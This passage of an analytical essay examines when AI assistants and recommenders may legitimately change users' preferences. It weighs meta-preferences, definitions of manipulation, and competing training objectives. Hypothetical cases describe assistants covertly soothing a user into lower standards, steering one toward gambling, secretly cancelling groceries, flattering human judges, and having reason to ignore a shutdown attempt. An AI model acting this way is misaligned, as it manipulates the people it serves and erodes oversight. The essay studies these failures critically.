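An alternative is to ask people before the influence begins. They can't say much about a taste they don't have yet, but they may have views about how they would like to change.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who enjoys trashy films and wishes they didn't has a negative meta-preference about that enjoyment. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, sort the possibilities into four:

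| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to feel that way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes they felt otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the paper's two writers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People care about how their preferences change as well. Most are happy for study or experience to change them, but object to being tricked.

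Ashton and Franklin criticise methods that penalise a recommender for any "unnatural" shift in preferences, because users welcome some of these shifts. They argue that a recommender should learn users' meta-preferences, since only these can separate the welcome shifts from the rest. It could tell users what preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and let them say whether that is right. If it could predict how an item would change someone, it could also ask permission before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it.

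The comparison also shows how far off such consent is. A film board warns of violence it can see in the film and doesn't try to predict how the film will change a particular viewer. Nobody can yet predict well how recommendations will change a particular user either, as the attempts to measure induced shifts showed. Even a perfect forecast might not be enough. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, point out that transformative experiences change what people care about in ways they can't fully anticipate, so people who agree to one don't quite know what they are agreeing to.

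Ravi's case is easy to judge because he asked for the course and knew it would change him a little. Mara's is hard because nobody asked her what changes she would accept. If someone had, she might have said she was open to new hobbies but never wanted to give up singing. The pottery class fits her openness to new hobbies but conflicts with her wish to keep singing.

Leo would surely have refused if someone had offered him a gambling habit on the first day. But suppose the assistant asks for his consent at every step. He enjoys the free game, so he agrees to join the league, and he enjoys the league, so he agrees to the free bet. By the time the assistant mentions betting every evening, he already bets every weekend. Prior consent protects Leo only if he gives it before the first step and somebody can describe where the steps lead.

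Alice's first instruction is a clear meta-preference, since she says what she wants to happen if her wants change. On this criterion the assistant should refuse to order the fast food. Refusing seems right if she is just hungry and tired, but silly if her health problem has cleared up and she wants a burger to celebrate. She might also be asking because the assistant has spent months telling her not to worry. She could use the same words in all three cases, so the assistant couldn't tell from the wording alone which one applies.

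Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but acknowledge that a recommender might learn to change meta-preferences too, so that its other influence would then count as permitted. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Alice had made her rule on a whim and now badly wanted a meal with friends, few people would want the assistant to hold her to the rule.

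### Asking at both times

Approval afterwards may be too easy to create, and agreement beforehand may be too uninformed. Pettigrew shows that requiring both can also go wrong. Suppose someone values a childless life at 120 and a life as a parent at 128. If they have a child, they will then value their life as a parent at only 12 and the childless alternative at 8.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
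|---|---|---|
| Before, or if they stay childless | 120 | 128 |
| After becoming a parent | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge toward it passes the test, even though the nudge takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12.

Pettigrew's solution is to average each life's value across the person's earlier and later selves, using weights the person chooses. The averages must favour the nudge both before and after it. If the earlier self counts three times as much as the later one, parenthood scores $\tfrac34 \times 128 + \tfrac14 \times 12 = 99$, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails.

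Pettigrew applies the same method to the person who would come to love the adopted child. He supposes that they value childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8 beforehand, but would value parenthood at 128 afterwards. Parenthood then scores $\tfrac34 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 128 = 38$, compared with 12 for childlessness. Pettigrew concludes that the government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt, even though they don't currently want to.

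Here the intensity of the later enthusiasm does nearly all the work. Parenthood beats childlessness as long as the later self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. Compare Mara, and suppose that she valued singing at 7 and pottery at 2, that she now values pottery at 8, and that singing would have stayed at 7 if she had kept it up. If her later self has weight $w$, pottery scores

$$2(1-w) + 8w = 2 + 6w,$$

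which exceeds 7 only if $w$ is more than five-sixths. The suggestion therefore fails under most weights. But if the assistant had turned her into a fanatic who valued pottery at 100, about a twentieth would be enough. A test like this would reward a system for making people wildly enthusiastic, or for making them use bigger numbers.

The weights are also hard to determine. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say and how they have chosen in the past. Someone who says they wouldn't recognise themselves as a parent probably gives that future self little weight. But many people have never settled how much their future selves should count, and an assistant that guesses the weights has again made the decision for them.

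### How the influence works

People's approval can be mistaken both before and after their preferences change, so perhaps we should judge the influence itself. It seems more acceptable if people can see it and refuse it, and if their response to it is based on reasons.

Influence that fails such conditions is often called manipulation, but the term has no agreed definition. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort existing definitions by four features and find problems with each.

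One of the four is incentive, meaning the system earns more reward in training if it influences people. This is the easiest to examine because engineers can study how they trained the system. But a system may not act on an incentive, and it can manipulate people without one. For example, a language model can learn manipulative language from the human writing it was trained on.

Another consideration is intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the effect serves some objective. One test is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. To check for foresight, researchers would need access to the system's predictions, which language models don't store in an easily accessible form.

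A third feature is covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to or resist an influence they don't know about. But by this measure nearly every modern assistant is covert, since even its makers don't fully understand how it picks its suggestions. Asking users whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because being asked makes them more likely to say yes.

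The last is harm, meaning that people are worse off than they would have been without the influence. This again raises the difficulties of choosing a baseline. Harm may also not be necessary for manipulation. If a government registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, many more people become donors, mostly because changing the form takes effort. Some would call that manipulation even though it serves a good cause.

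Ravi's course does well on all four. It is open, he can stop at any time, and he has a reason for every lesson. The assistant also openly refuses to order Alice's burger, and it can give her the reason in her own words. But she can't turn the refusal off. Letting her do so would make her instruction useless, while preventing her breaks the rule that people should be able to refuse an influence. A reasonable compromise would let her cancel the instruction, but only from the next morning.

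The soothing fails badly, because Alice thinks the assistant is comforting her and doesn't know it is also lowering her standards. Leo's case is harder to judge, because he could see every suggestion and easily decline it, and a free prediction game is harmless. But he couldn't see the sequence, and a reviewer who assessed the suggestions one at a time would approve all of them.

Mara could see the suggestion and could have ignored it, but she couldn't see why the assistant made it. A useful test is whether the suggestion would still have worked if the card had given the real reason for it. "You once wrote that you missed working with your hands" would have done no harm, but "People who take a weekly class accept more of our suggestions" would probably have put her off. The test requires knowing the real reason, though, and an assistant can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how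 its training led it to suggest pottery.

The demand for reasons is too strict if only arguments count. Mara can't learn what clay feels like from an argument, and a moving story can change people for the better without giving them premises. A more sensible test is whether people could still respond to reasons against what they have come to want. Mara would presumably stop if she developed a bad wrist, but Leo has excellent reasons to stop and hasn't.

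Telling people about an influence and letting them refuse it also protect them less than one would hope. Warning people that the writing assistants were slanted didn't help, and Ashton and Franklin agree with some philosophers that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works.

### Where the preference came from

The last approach is to look at the whole history of a preference. In the 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster examined the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that shifts, without the person noticing, to fit what they can get. The fox's contentment is a poor reason to keep the grapes out of reach. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately change what they want, as when someone who can't afford wine trains themselves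 to enjoy tea.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a more general test in his 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History*. A desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. Their reflection must also be reasonably rational and free from self-deception, and nothing can have interfered with their ability to reflect. Unlike approval afterwards, this test has people judge the process that changed them rather than the result, so Mara could love pottery and still object to how she came to it.

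Christman's test works well for Hayek's examples. Readers whose teachers got them to like Austen will rarely object to that influence when they look back on it, even though they didn't choose those teachers. A stricter rule, that people must choose their own influences, would make nearly all tastes illegitimate.

Franklin and colleagues describe a similar view from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to influences that leave people unable to understand why they have a preference. In his view, learning and character planning are acceptable, but manipulation and addiction that others induce are not.

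Ravi's case passes easily because learning a language for his partner's parents is character planning. Leo's fails because a person in the grip of a gambling habit isn't well placed to reflect on it, and because he would probably have resisted if he had seen the whole path. The soothed Alice closely resembles the fox, since she found eating well hard and came to feel that it didn't matter.

In Mara's case, the test matters more for the choir than for the pottery. Once the assistant had filled her Thursdays, singing became the harder option. Her indifference to the choir is sour grapes if she stopped caring only because it had become awkward to attend. But if she had grown tired of the choir and pottery gave her something better to do, the way she changed hobbies is no worse than the way most people do.

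In practice, the test depends on people's judgement of what happened to them, which was unreliable in the slanted-assistant experiments. Christman's requirement that nothing has interfered with the person's reflection is meant to exclude such cases. But with an assistant that is present every day, neither the user nor anyone else can easily check whether this requirement is met.

### Where the criteria disagree

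The table lists a verdict for each case under each of the four criteria. Alice appears twice because refusing her request and soothing her are different actions.

| Case | Approves afterwards | Would have agreed beforehand | Acceptable process | Acceptable history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi learns Portuguese | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mara takes up pottery | Yes | Nobody asked | Unclear, as the motive was hidden | Depends on why she stopped singing |
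| The assistant refuses Alice's order | Not that evening | Yes | Open, but she can't decline it | Yes |
| The assistant soothes Alice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leo takes up gambling | Depends when he is asked | No | Each step yes, the sequence no | No |

Soothing Alice clearly meets only one of the criteria, approval afterwards, which is also the easiest for a company to measure. In a satisfaction survey, the assistant that soothes her would score higher than the one that keeps its promise.

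It would still be a mistake to disregard what people think afterwards. Otherwise, Alice would be bound for life by her earlier preferences, and Ravi would have to finish a course he had come to hate. People do learn things their earlier selves didn't know, and their later views are often the best evidence of that. But we can't use those views to distinguish learning from the effects of influence.

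The refusal to order fast food divides people for a different reason. They can agree on every fact about Alice and still disagree about whether she may bind her later self. Someone who thinks she has that right will want assistants to keep such promises, while someone who thinks only her present wishes count will find the refusal insulting. More evidence about her health or habits would not settle the disagreement, although it would help both of them to know whether the assistant had changed her mind.

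The suggestion to Mara doesn't clearly fail any of the criteria, and it clearly meets only one, approval afterwards. I think that's the right result given how little we know about her. Evidence of the assistant's motive, and of what she thought about her singing before the first card, would matter much more than another year of top marks for the class.

### The same numbers, two stories

Carroll and colleagues model people's changing preferences as changing reward functions. They give a reason to doubt that a computer could always use a description of who prefers what to work out whether an influence is legitimate.

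In one example, Bob doesn't want to watch conspiracy videos at first, but wants more of them once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Most people feel that the system should leave Bob alone, and that the views he holds as a conspiracy theorist shouldn't count because the system produced them.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose Bob has hardly left his flat since an accident. He rates a quiet day at home at +10 and a short walk with a neighbour at −100. After one walk, he rates walks at +100 and staying in at −100. If the assistant stops arranging walks, his fear returns. Many people would say that the assistant should arrange them, and that the frightened Bob's views should count for less.

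Every number is the same as in the conspiracy example, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the videos and the walks the same way. Anyone who judges the two cases differently will think the rule gets at least one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. But if every version of Bob preferred the same policy, there would be no conflict to resolve.

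A more detailed model could separate the two stories by including whether the videos are false, whether Bob knows what the assistant is doing, and whether he once said that he wanted to get out more. This would be worth doing, but the people who build the model would have to decide which of those facts matter and how much, and they would then be choosing among the criteria for legitimate influence.

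Small changes to the story also affect whether people approve. Suppose the assistant gets Bob out of the flat by secretly cancelling his grocery delivery, so that he has to walk to the shop with his neighbour. He is just as frightened beforehand and just as pleased afterwards, and every number stays the same, but some people who approved of the walks will change their minds.

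## Objectives meant to respect users' preferences

If people's preferences stayed the same, the obvious way to train an assistant would be to reward it for satisfying them. But preferences change, partly because of the assistant, so engineers also have to decide whether to use the preferences a user started with, the ones they have later, or the ones they would have had without an assistant. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. Some reward an assistant for influence that its users would object to, and others are so restrictive that they often rule out any help at all.

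The comparison already assumes that the engineers know how every version of a person would score every outcome, so better data about users wouldn't remove the problem.

### Choosing which version of the user keeps score

Write $R_\theta(t)$ for the score that a person in state $\theta$ would give to what happens at step $t$. Real-time reward, the objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, adds up $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, so each version of Bob scores the steps he lives through. Final reward uses the last version for everything:

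$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t).$$

People often judge best in hindsight, which is a reason to score an assistant's actions by the user's later preferences. But the assistant can change those preferences. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he gives every conspiracy video 100, including the first one, which the original Bob would have scored at −100. Influencing him therefore scores higher than not influencing him, 100 to 10, even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that the standard way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people compare finished answers and training favours the kind they prefer. An answer that flatters the judge or hides its faults can win such a comparison.

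Initial reward goes to the other extreme and scores everything by the person as they were at the start:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t).$$

One approach is to score an assistant by the preferences the user had at the start. The reasoning is that the assistant then can't raise its score by changing those preferences. This works in the example of Bob, because his initial preferences give a reward of 10 per step for doing nothing and −100 for each conspiracy video.

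An assistant trained on initial reward, which scores outcomes by the user's original preferences, can still change what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he loses the ambition and hates the life, scoring it at −10 per step. An assistant trained on initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there because he originally wanted to be a poet. In doing so, it moves him away from the preferences it is serving.

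Under the final reward objective, the best policy is to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop. He then drops poetry and regains his old ambition, and once he is ambitious again, he approves of all the time he spent being miserable.

Natural-shift reward tries to let people grow. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the assistant had done nothing:

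$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{inaction})\, R_\theta(t).$$

If a fashion for ceramics would have raised Mara's liking for pottery from 2 to 3 anyway, the assistant uses 3. The 2022 penalty on induced shifts is similar, but its baseline is a random recommender instead of inaction. This objective doesn't reward the assistant for helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is much of why people have tutors and therapists. It also fails to protect Derek, because he would stay ambitious if left alone, so the assistant still steers him into writing poems.

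The remaining option of this kind is privileged reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$, where $\theta^*$ is whichever version of the person the engineers trust most. They could choose the person without cognitive biases. They could also use Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

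This would be fine if the engineers chose well, but nobody can interview a person who knows everything and has no biases. The engineers would have to infer that person's wishes from what the real person does, which requires a theory of how people make mistakes. Without one, Carroll and colleagues note, a system watching an unskilled chess player may infer that the player is trying to lose. Somebody also still has to choose $\theta^*$. It could be the preferences of the ambitious Derek, who would then become an unhappy poet, or those of the unhappy poet, which would lead Derek never to try.

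### Lock-in

Suppose engineers measure Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Under initial reward, the best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovers and asks the assistant to stop, the best policy is to ignore him and convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that a system preserves preferences that a person would otherwise have abandoned.

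Measuring Bob's preferences again every few months may not help. Once the assistant has kept them from changing, he will sincerely report the same preferences each time, and the engineers will take this as confirmation.

Lock-in can also involve ordinary preferences. Another example from Carroll and colleagues uses *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. One player is a person who can either put onions in pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and who comes to like whichever job they do. At first they like only carrying soups. Delivering one onion would raise their taste for onions from 0 to a half. A robot partner scored by the player's initial taste has an incentive to stop them from ever delivering an onion, even when they are walking past the onions and one more would raise the team's score. Real-time reward gives the robot the opposite incentive. Each soup needs three onions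 but only one trip to the counter, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. The robot could therefore block the plates until the player gives in and starts delivering onions.

A proactive assistant could do the same to its user without the user noticing. If it relied on a profile of Mara's tastes from last January, it would have no reason to mention a friend's invitation to a pottery fair, and some reason to rank the email low in her inbox. If she didn't see the email, she couldn't object to how the assistant had handled it.

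### Why the cautious objectives favour inaction

The engineers could instead use myopic reward, which maximises only $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, the current user's score for the current step. The assistant then gains nothing from changing the user to get higher scores later. Carroll and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because clickbait raises the score within a single step, the assistant becomes less capable, and engineers often can't tell whether a system is myopic. A myopic assistant also encourages Derek, since the ambitious Derek likes the idea of poetry right now, and it keeps showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already believes in them.

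Constrained reward keeps the real-time objective but allows only policies that leave the course of the user's preferences exactly as it would have been:

$$\max_\pi U_{\text{RT}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \text{inaction}).$$

This constraint prevents steering, but it would also have ruled out the Portuguese course Ravi asked for, because the course got him interested in Brazilian football. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

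Their own proposal drops the attempt to avoid influence and asks for unanimity. A policy $\pi$ passes if every version of the user that the assistant could bring about prefers it to inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

From the policies that pass, the assistant must pick one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. The table shows the best policy for each man under each objective, assuming that Bob starts out normal and the horizon is at least three steps.

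| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | Depends on which Bob the engineers trust | Depends on which Derek they trust |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
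| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Unanimity | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues mark inaction as the better outcome for both men, but they acknowledge that readers may disagree. One might well disagree about Derek, who also loses something if he never writes any of what he most wanted to write.

Unanimity so often ends in inaction because each version of the user has a veto, and considering more versions can only add vetoes. Suppose each of 20 versions would approve a suggestion with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All of them approve with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With 100 versions, the probability is less than 1%. Versions of one person agree more often than independent ones would, but an assistant that can suggest anything can also produce a great many versions. Some of them would exist only if the assistant behaved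 badly, such as a Bob it led to believe in conspiracies, and that Bob could still veto how the assistant treats a Bob without those beliefs.

Unanimity also doesn't guarantee that the person ends up better off. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Unanimity favors this policy because every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one. Yet the relaxed Charlie scored his situation at −1, and the anxious Charlie scores his at −5. The rule compares the two policies separately for each version of Charlie, so the anxiety lowers both of the anxious Charlie's scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. Pettigrew's example of the would-be parent showed the same problem.

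Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help their friends acceptably without any theory of changing selves. That is a fair point, but friends usually have other concerns and don't constantly test suggestions on millions of people.

### Staying uncertain and asking

The eight objectives all assume that the assistant knows what each version of the user wants. In an assistance game, the assistant has to learn this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The user and the assistant share a single reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the user knows. The assistant begins with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these as it watches what the user does, valuing a click or a yes only as evidence about $\theta$.

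Say that the assistant gives a 60% chance that booking a class is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking without asking has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If it asks, and the user agrees only when the class is worth it, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of an action,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0),$$

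so a user who knows their own mind should make the decision, as long as asking costs nothing. This is Horvitz's option of asking first, with the difference that the assistant also learns from the answer. The same argument gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

Solving such games was long impractical except in toy cases. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues made good progress in *AssistanceZero* (2025), where an assistant helps construct a building in Minecraft without being told the design. The number of possible designs has about 400 digits. People who built with the assistant needed significantly fewer actions. Building is a fair test of working out a goal from someone's behaviour, but getting help with construction does little to change what people want to build.

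Ordinary chatbots don't reliably behave like players of an assistance game. *HumanAgencyBench*, a 2025 test by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, scores chatbots on six habits, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not trying to change the user's values. It found low to moderate support for users' agency overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on leaving users' values alone, which suggests that being helpful and thoughtful is a separate skill from showing restraint about values. Those models are now old, and the test doesn't cover unrequested suggestions because it used written requests.

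One objection to assistance games is that the assistant has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, booking the class is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption takes away 0.2. Skipping the question is fine if the confidence is justified, but an assistant that starts with mistaken assumptions about what people can want may become confident and wrong. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such an assistant can then have reason to ignore a person's attempt to stop it.

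A worse problem for unrequested suggestions is that the standard game assumes $\theta$ is fixed from the start. If ten pottery classes create a taste for pottery, the assistant will treat the user's growing enthusiasm as evidence of a taste they always had, because it cannot represent the possibility that the classes created it. Engineers could let $\theta$ change during the game, but they would then have to say which $\theta$ counts, which leads back to the list of eight.

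### Removing the reward for changed tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a more targeted fix in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). An assistant's action can affect its reward along several causal paths. A film suggestion can please somebody because it suits their present taste, and it can also change their taste so that later suggestions please them more. The engineers mark the user's preferences as "delicate" and compute the reward as though the action had no effect on them. The assistant is still rewarded for suiting the user's present taste, but not for changing it.

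The earlier choice between a film and a series shows what this does. The film brought an expected 6 over ten evenings and the first episode brought 6.88, because a viewer who watched it would accept later offers with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. Suppose that the whole rise comes from a change in taste. With that path removed, the later evenings count as 0.6 whatever happens, and the series is worth only

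$$0.4 + 9 \times 0.6 = 5.8.$$

The system now offers the film. If instead the viewer watches the next episode just to learn who the murderer is, their taste hasn't changed and the 0.9 should arguably stay the same. The engineers have to decide whether the viewer's taste has changed before they can compute anything, and that was hard to tell even with months of data.

The method also removes only the reward for changing people, so the changes may still happen. Carroll and colleagues point out that the approach relies on side effects being milder than the changes a system is rewarded for causing, and that the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' own paper doesn't meet this condition. Carroll and colleagues also group the method with natural-shift reward, which would mean it doesn't help Derek.

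Ashton and Franklin raise the opposite objection, that a path-specific assistant gets no credit even for changes that its user wants. One could exempt changes that users request in advance, which seems sensible for Ravi, but users can't request a taste they have never heard of.

Still, this may be the most useful of the approaches here against accidental steering. It makes steering less likely to earn reward, and engineers don't have to decide which tastes are good. They do need a fair estimate of how a person's preferences would have developed without the steering.

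### Keeping options open

An assistant could also try to help without assuming anything about what the user wants, for example by increasing the user's empowerment. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. If each action leads to one certain outcome, empowerment is $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. Someone who can spend an evening in four different ways has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone with eight ways has 3.

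In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase a version of empowerment that depends on what people actually do. With simulated partners, their method outperformed earlier empowerment methods at clearing obstacles in a grid, and it also worked in the game *Overcooked*.

That version happens to penalise steering toward predictable wants. Take the user who was equally likely to want singing, pottery, films or a walk, and who after a year of suggestions wanted pottery on 70% of evenings. Their choice used to carry 2 bits of information about how the evening would go. It now carries

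$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}.$$

An assistant rewarded for accepted suggestions gained from this change, and an assistant rewarded for empowerment would lose by it.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to programming. Their assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the programmer faces a real choice. Eighteen people compared it with a strong alternative and preferred it 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. The group was small, but the behaviour is attractive, and it is nearly the opposite of finishing someone's argument about social media for them.

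Counting options is a flawed objective because people also want to use their options up. Devotion to a choir, a language or a spouse makes a person more predictable. An assistant that protected Mara's options above everything would have had reason to discourage her from joining the choir. The number of outcomes also depends on how finely the engineers divide them, so thirty brands of clay might count for more than one friendship. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner reported in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) that, in simulations with more than one person, an assistant that increases one person's empowerment can greatly reduce another's.

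### What developers' rules require

Companies mostly don't publish the rewards they train assistants on, but they do publish rules of conduct. OpenAI's rules are called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

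*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. According to OpenAI, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think, and it may raise these things. For example, it may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

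Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity they might want. So OpenAI permits unrequested suggestions as long as the model leaves the decision to the user, an arrangement close to an assistance game.

Alice's conflicting instructions get less attention. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models follow a chain of command from OpenAI through developers to users, because if models chose which instructions to follow based on their own idea of what is good, OpenAI would be left deciding what is moral. This ranking doesn't resolve Alice's conflict, since both instructions come from her. In earlier editions of the Spec, a later instruction generally replaced an earlier one from the same source, so Alice would get the burger.

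The rules give little guidance on which opportunities to raise or how often, and these passages don't settle whether a user's later enthusiasm should count in a suggestion's favour. According to Mowshowitz, under the new pages on context, the model should work what it remembers about a user into its replies silently or naturally where it can. This makes conversation smoother, but users may not learn what prompted a suggestion. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

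An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec included the aim of "avoiding steering users with an agenda", in the words of *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. This aim covers pottery suggestions that an advertiser pays for. It applies less clearly to a system that was given no agenda but learned to favour weekly classes because people who take them accept more suggestions. To prevent that, a company has to make commitments about training, and OpenAI says the Spec contains public commitments about training intent as well as behaviour. Outsiders can test an assistant's replies fairly easily, but they can't see the reward it was trained on.

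Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic wants Claude to share relevant information without being asked, and to consider people's deeper goals and wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, while respecting their right to decide. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, and wants them to return to Claude for the reasons they return to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

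The constitution also has a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset them if they found out, something has probably gone wrong. This is similar to asking whether a suggestion would still work if the user were shown the real reason for it. Both tests have the same weakness, since Claude may not know why its training led it to favour a particular suggestion, such as pottery. The "endorse on reflection" standard is similarly hard to apply when users reflect after their preferences have changed.

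OpenAI's dots add controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), before a dot pays for anything, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card number stays hidden from the dot and the shop. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026), a Chinese report on the December release, adds that dots need approval to sign in to websites. An activity view lists what a dot is doing, has done and is still watching, and users can delete tasks there.

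These checks are useful while agents still make mistakes. The same report mentions ShellBench, a test based on over ten million real interactions, in which the most advanced agents failed more than a third of the time. But the checks come too late to limit a suggestion's influence. Leo could have authorised each of his bets by fingerprint, but he would have learned more from a single page showing eight months of suggestions alongside his spending.

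Some users also get the suggestions without choosing to. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large companies.

### What each would do about the pottery class

Suppose, as before, that Mara initially values an evening of singing at 7 and an evening of pottery at 2, but values pottery at 8 once she has come to love it. Suppose also that this change takes ten weeks and that both activities are on Thursdays.

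If an assistant with real-time reward suggests the pottery class, it loses 5 points a week for ten weeks and then gains 1 point a week. It breaks even after 60 weeks, so it should suggest the class only if it counts reward for longer than that. With final reward, it suggests the class whenever ten weeks is enough time to change Mara, because the later Mara gives 8 even to the evenings when her bowls collapsed. With initial reward, it doesn't suggest the class, because she starts out rating pottery 2 and the alternative 7. Natural-shift reward gives the same result, because her liking for pottery would have reached only 3 on its own, still below 7. An assistant with myopic reward doesn't suggest the class either, but once she loves pottery it will keep her at it. Under unanimity, the earlier Mara vetoes the class.

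Most of these verdicts depend on the clash with choir. If the class were on Tuesdays, when Mara would otherwise have a free evening worth 1, even her earlier self would prefer pottery. Initial, natural-shift and myopic reward would favour the suggestion, and so would unanimity, provided that Mara could not come to hate clay. Only constrained reward would still forbid it, because the class would change what she wants. An assistant that reads her calendar could check for a clash before suggesting anything, which would protect her better than most of these objectives.

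In an assistance game, the assistant would treat her score of 2 for pottery as a guess, since she had never touched clay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she has an undiscovered taste worth 8. One trial evening then has an expected value of $0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 2 = 3.8$, which is 3.2 less than singing. If she has the taste, she gains 1 point over singing on every later Thursday, so the expected gain is 0.3 per week. These gains make up for the trial after 11 more weeks, so the assistant should propose a single evening and ask how it went, rather than book a whole term. If the classes themselves gave her the taste, though, the assistant would record it as one she already had.

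A path-specific assistant would do much the same if an old message showed that she missed working with her hands. Without such evidence it would stay quiet, because its objective would give no credit for enthusiasm that the class produced. An assistant trained on empowerment would tell her about the class, and probably about the birdwatchers too, but it would avoid filling her Thursdays by default and try to keep her place in the choir open.

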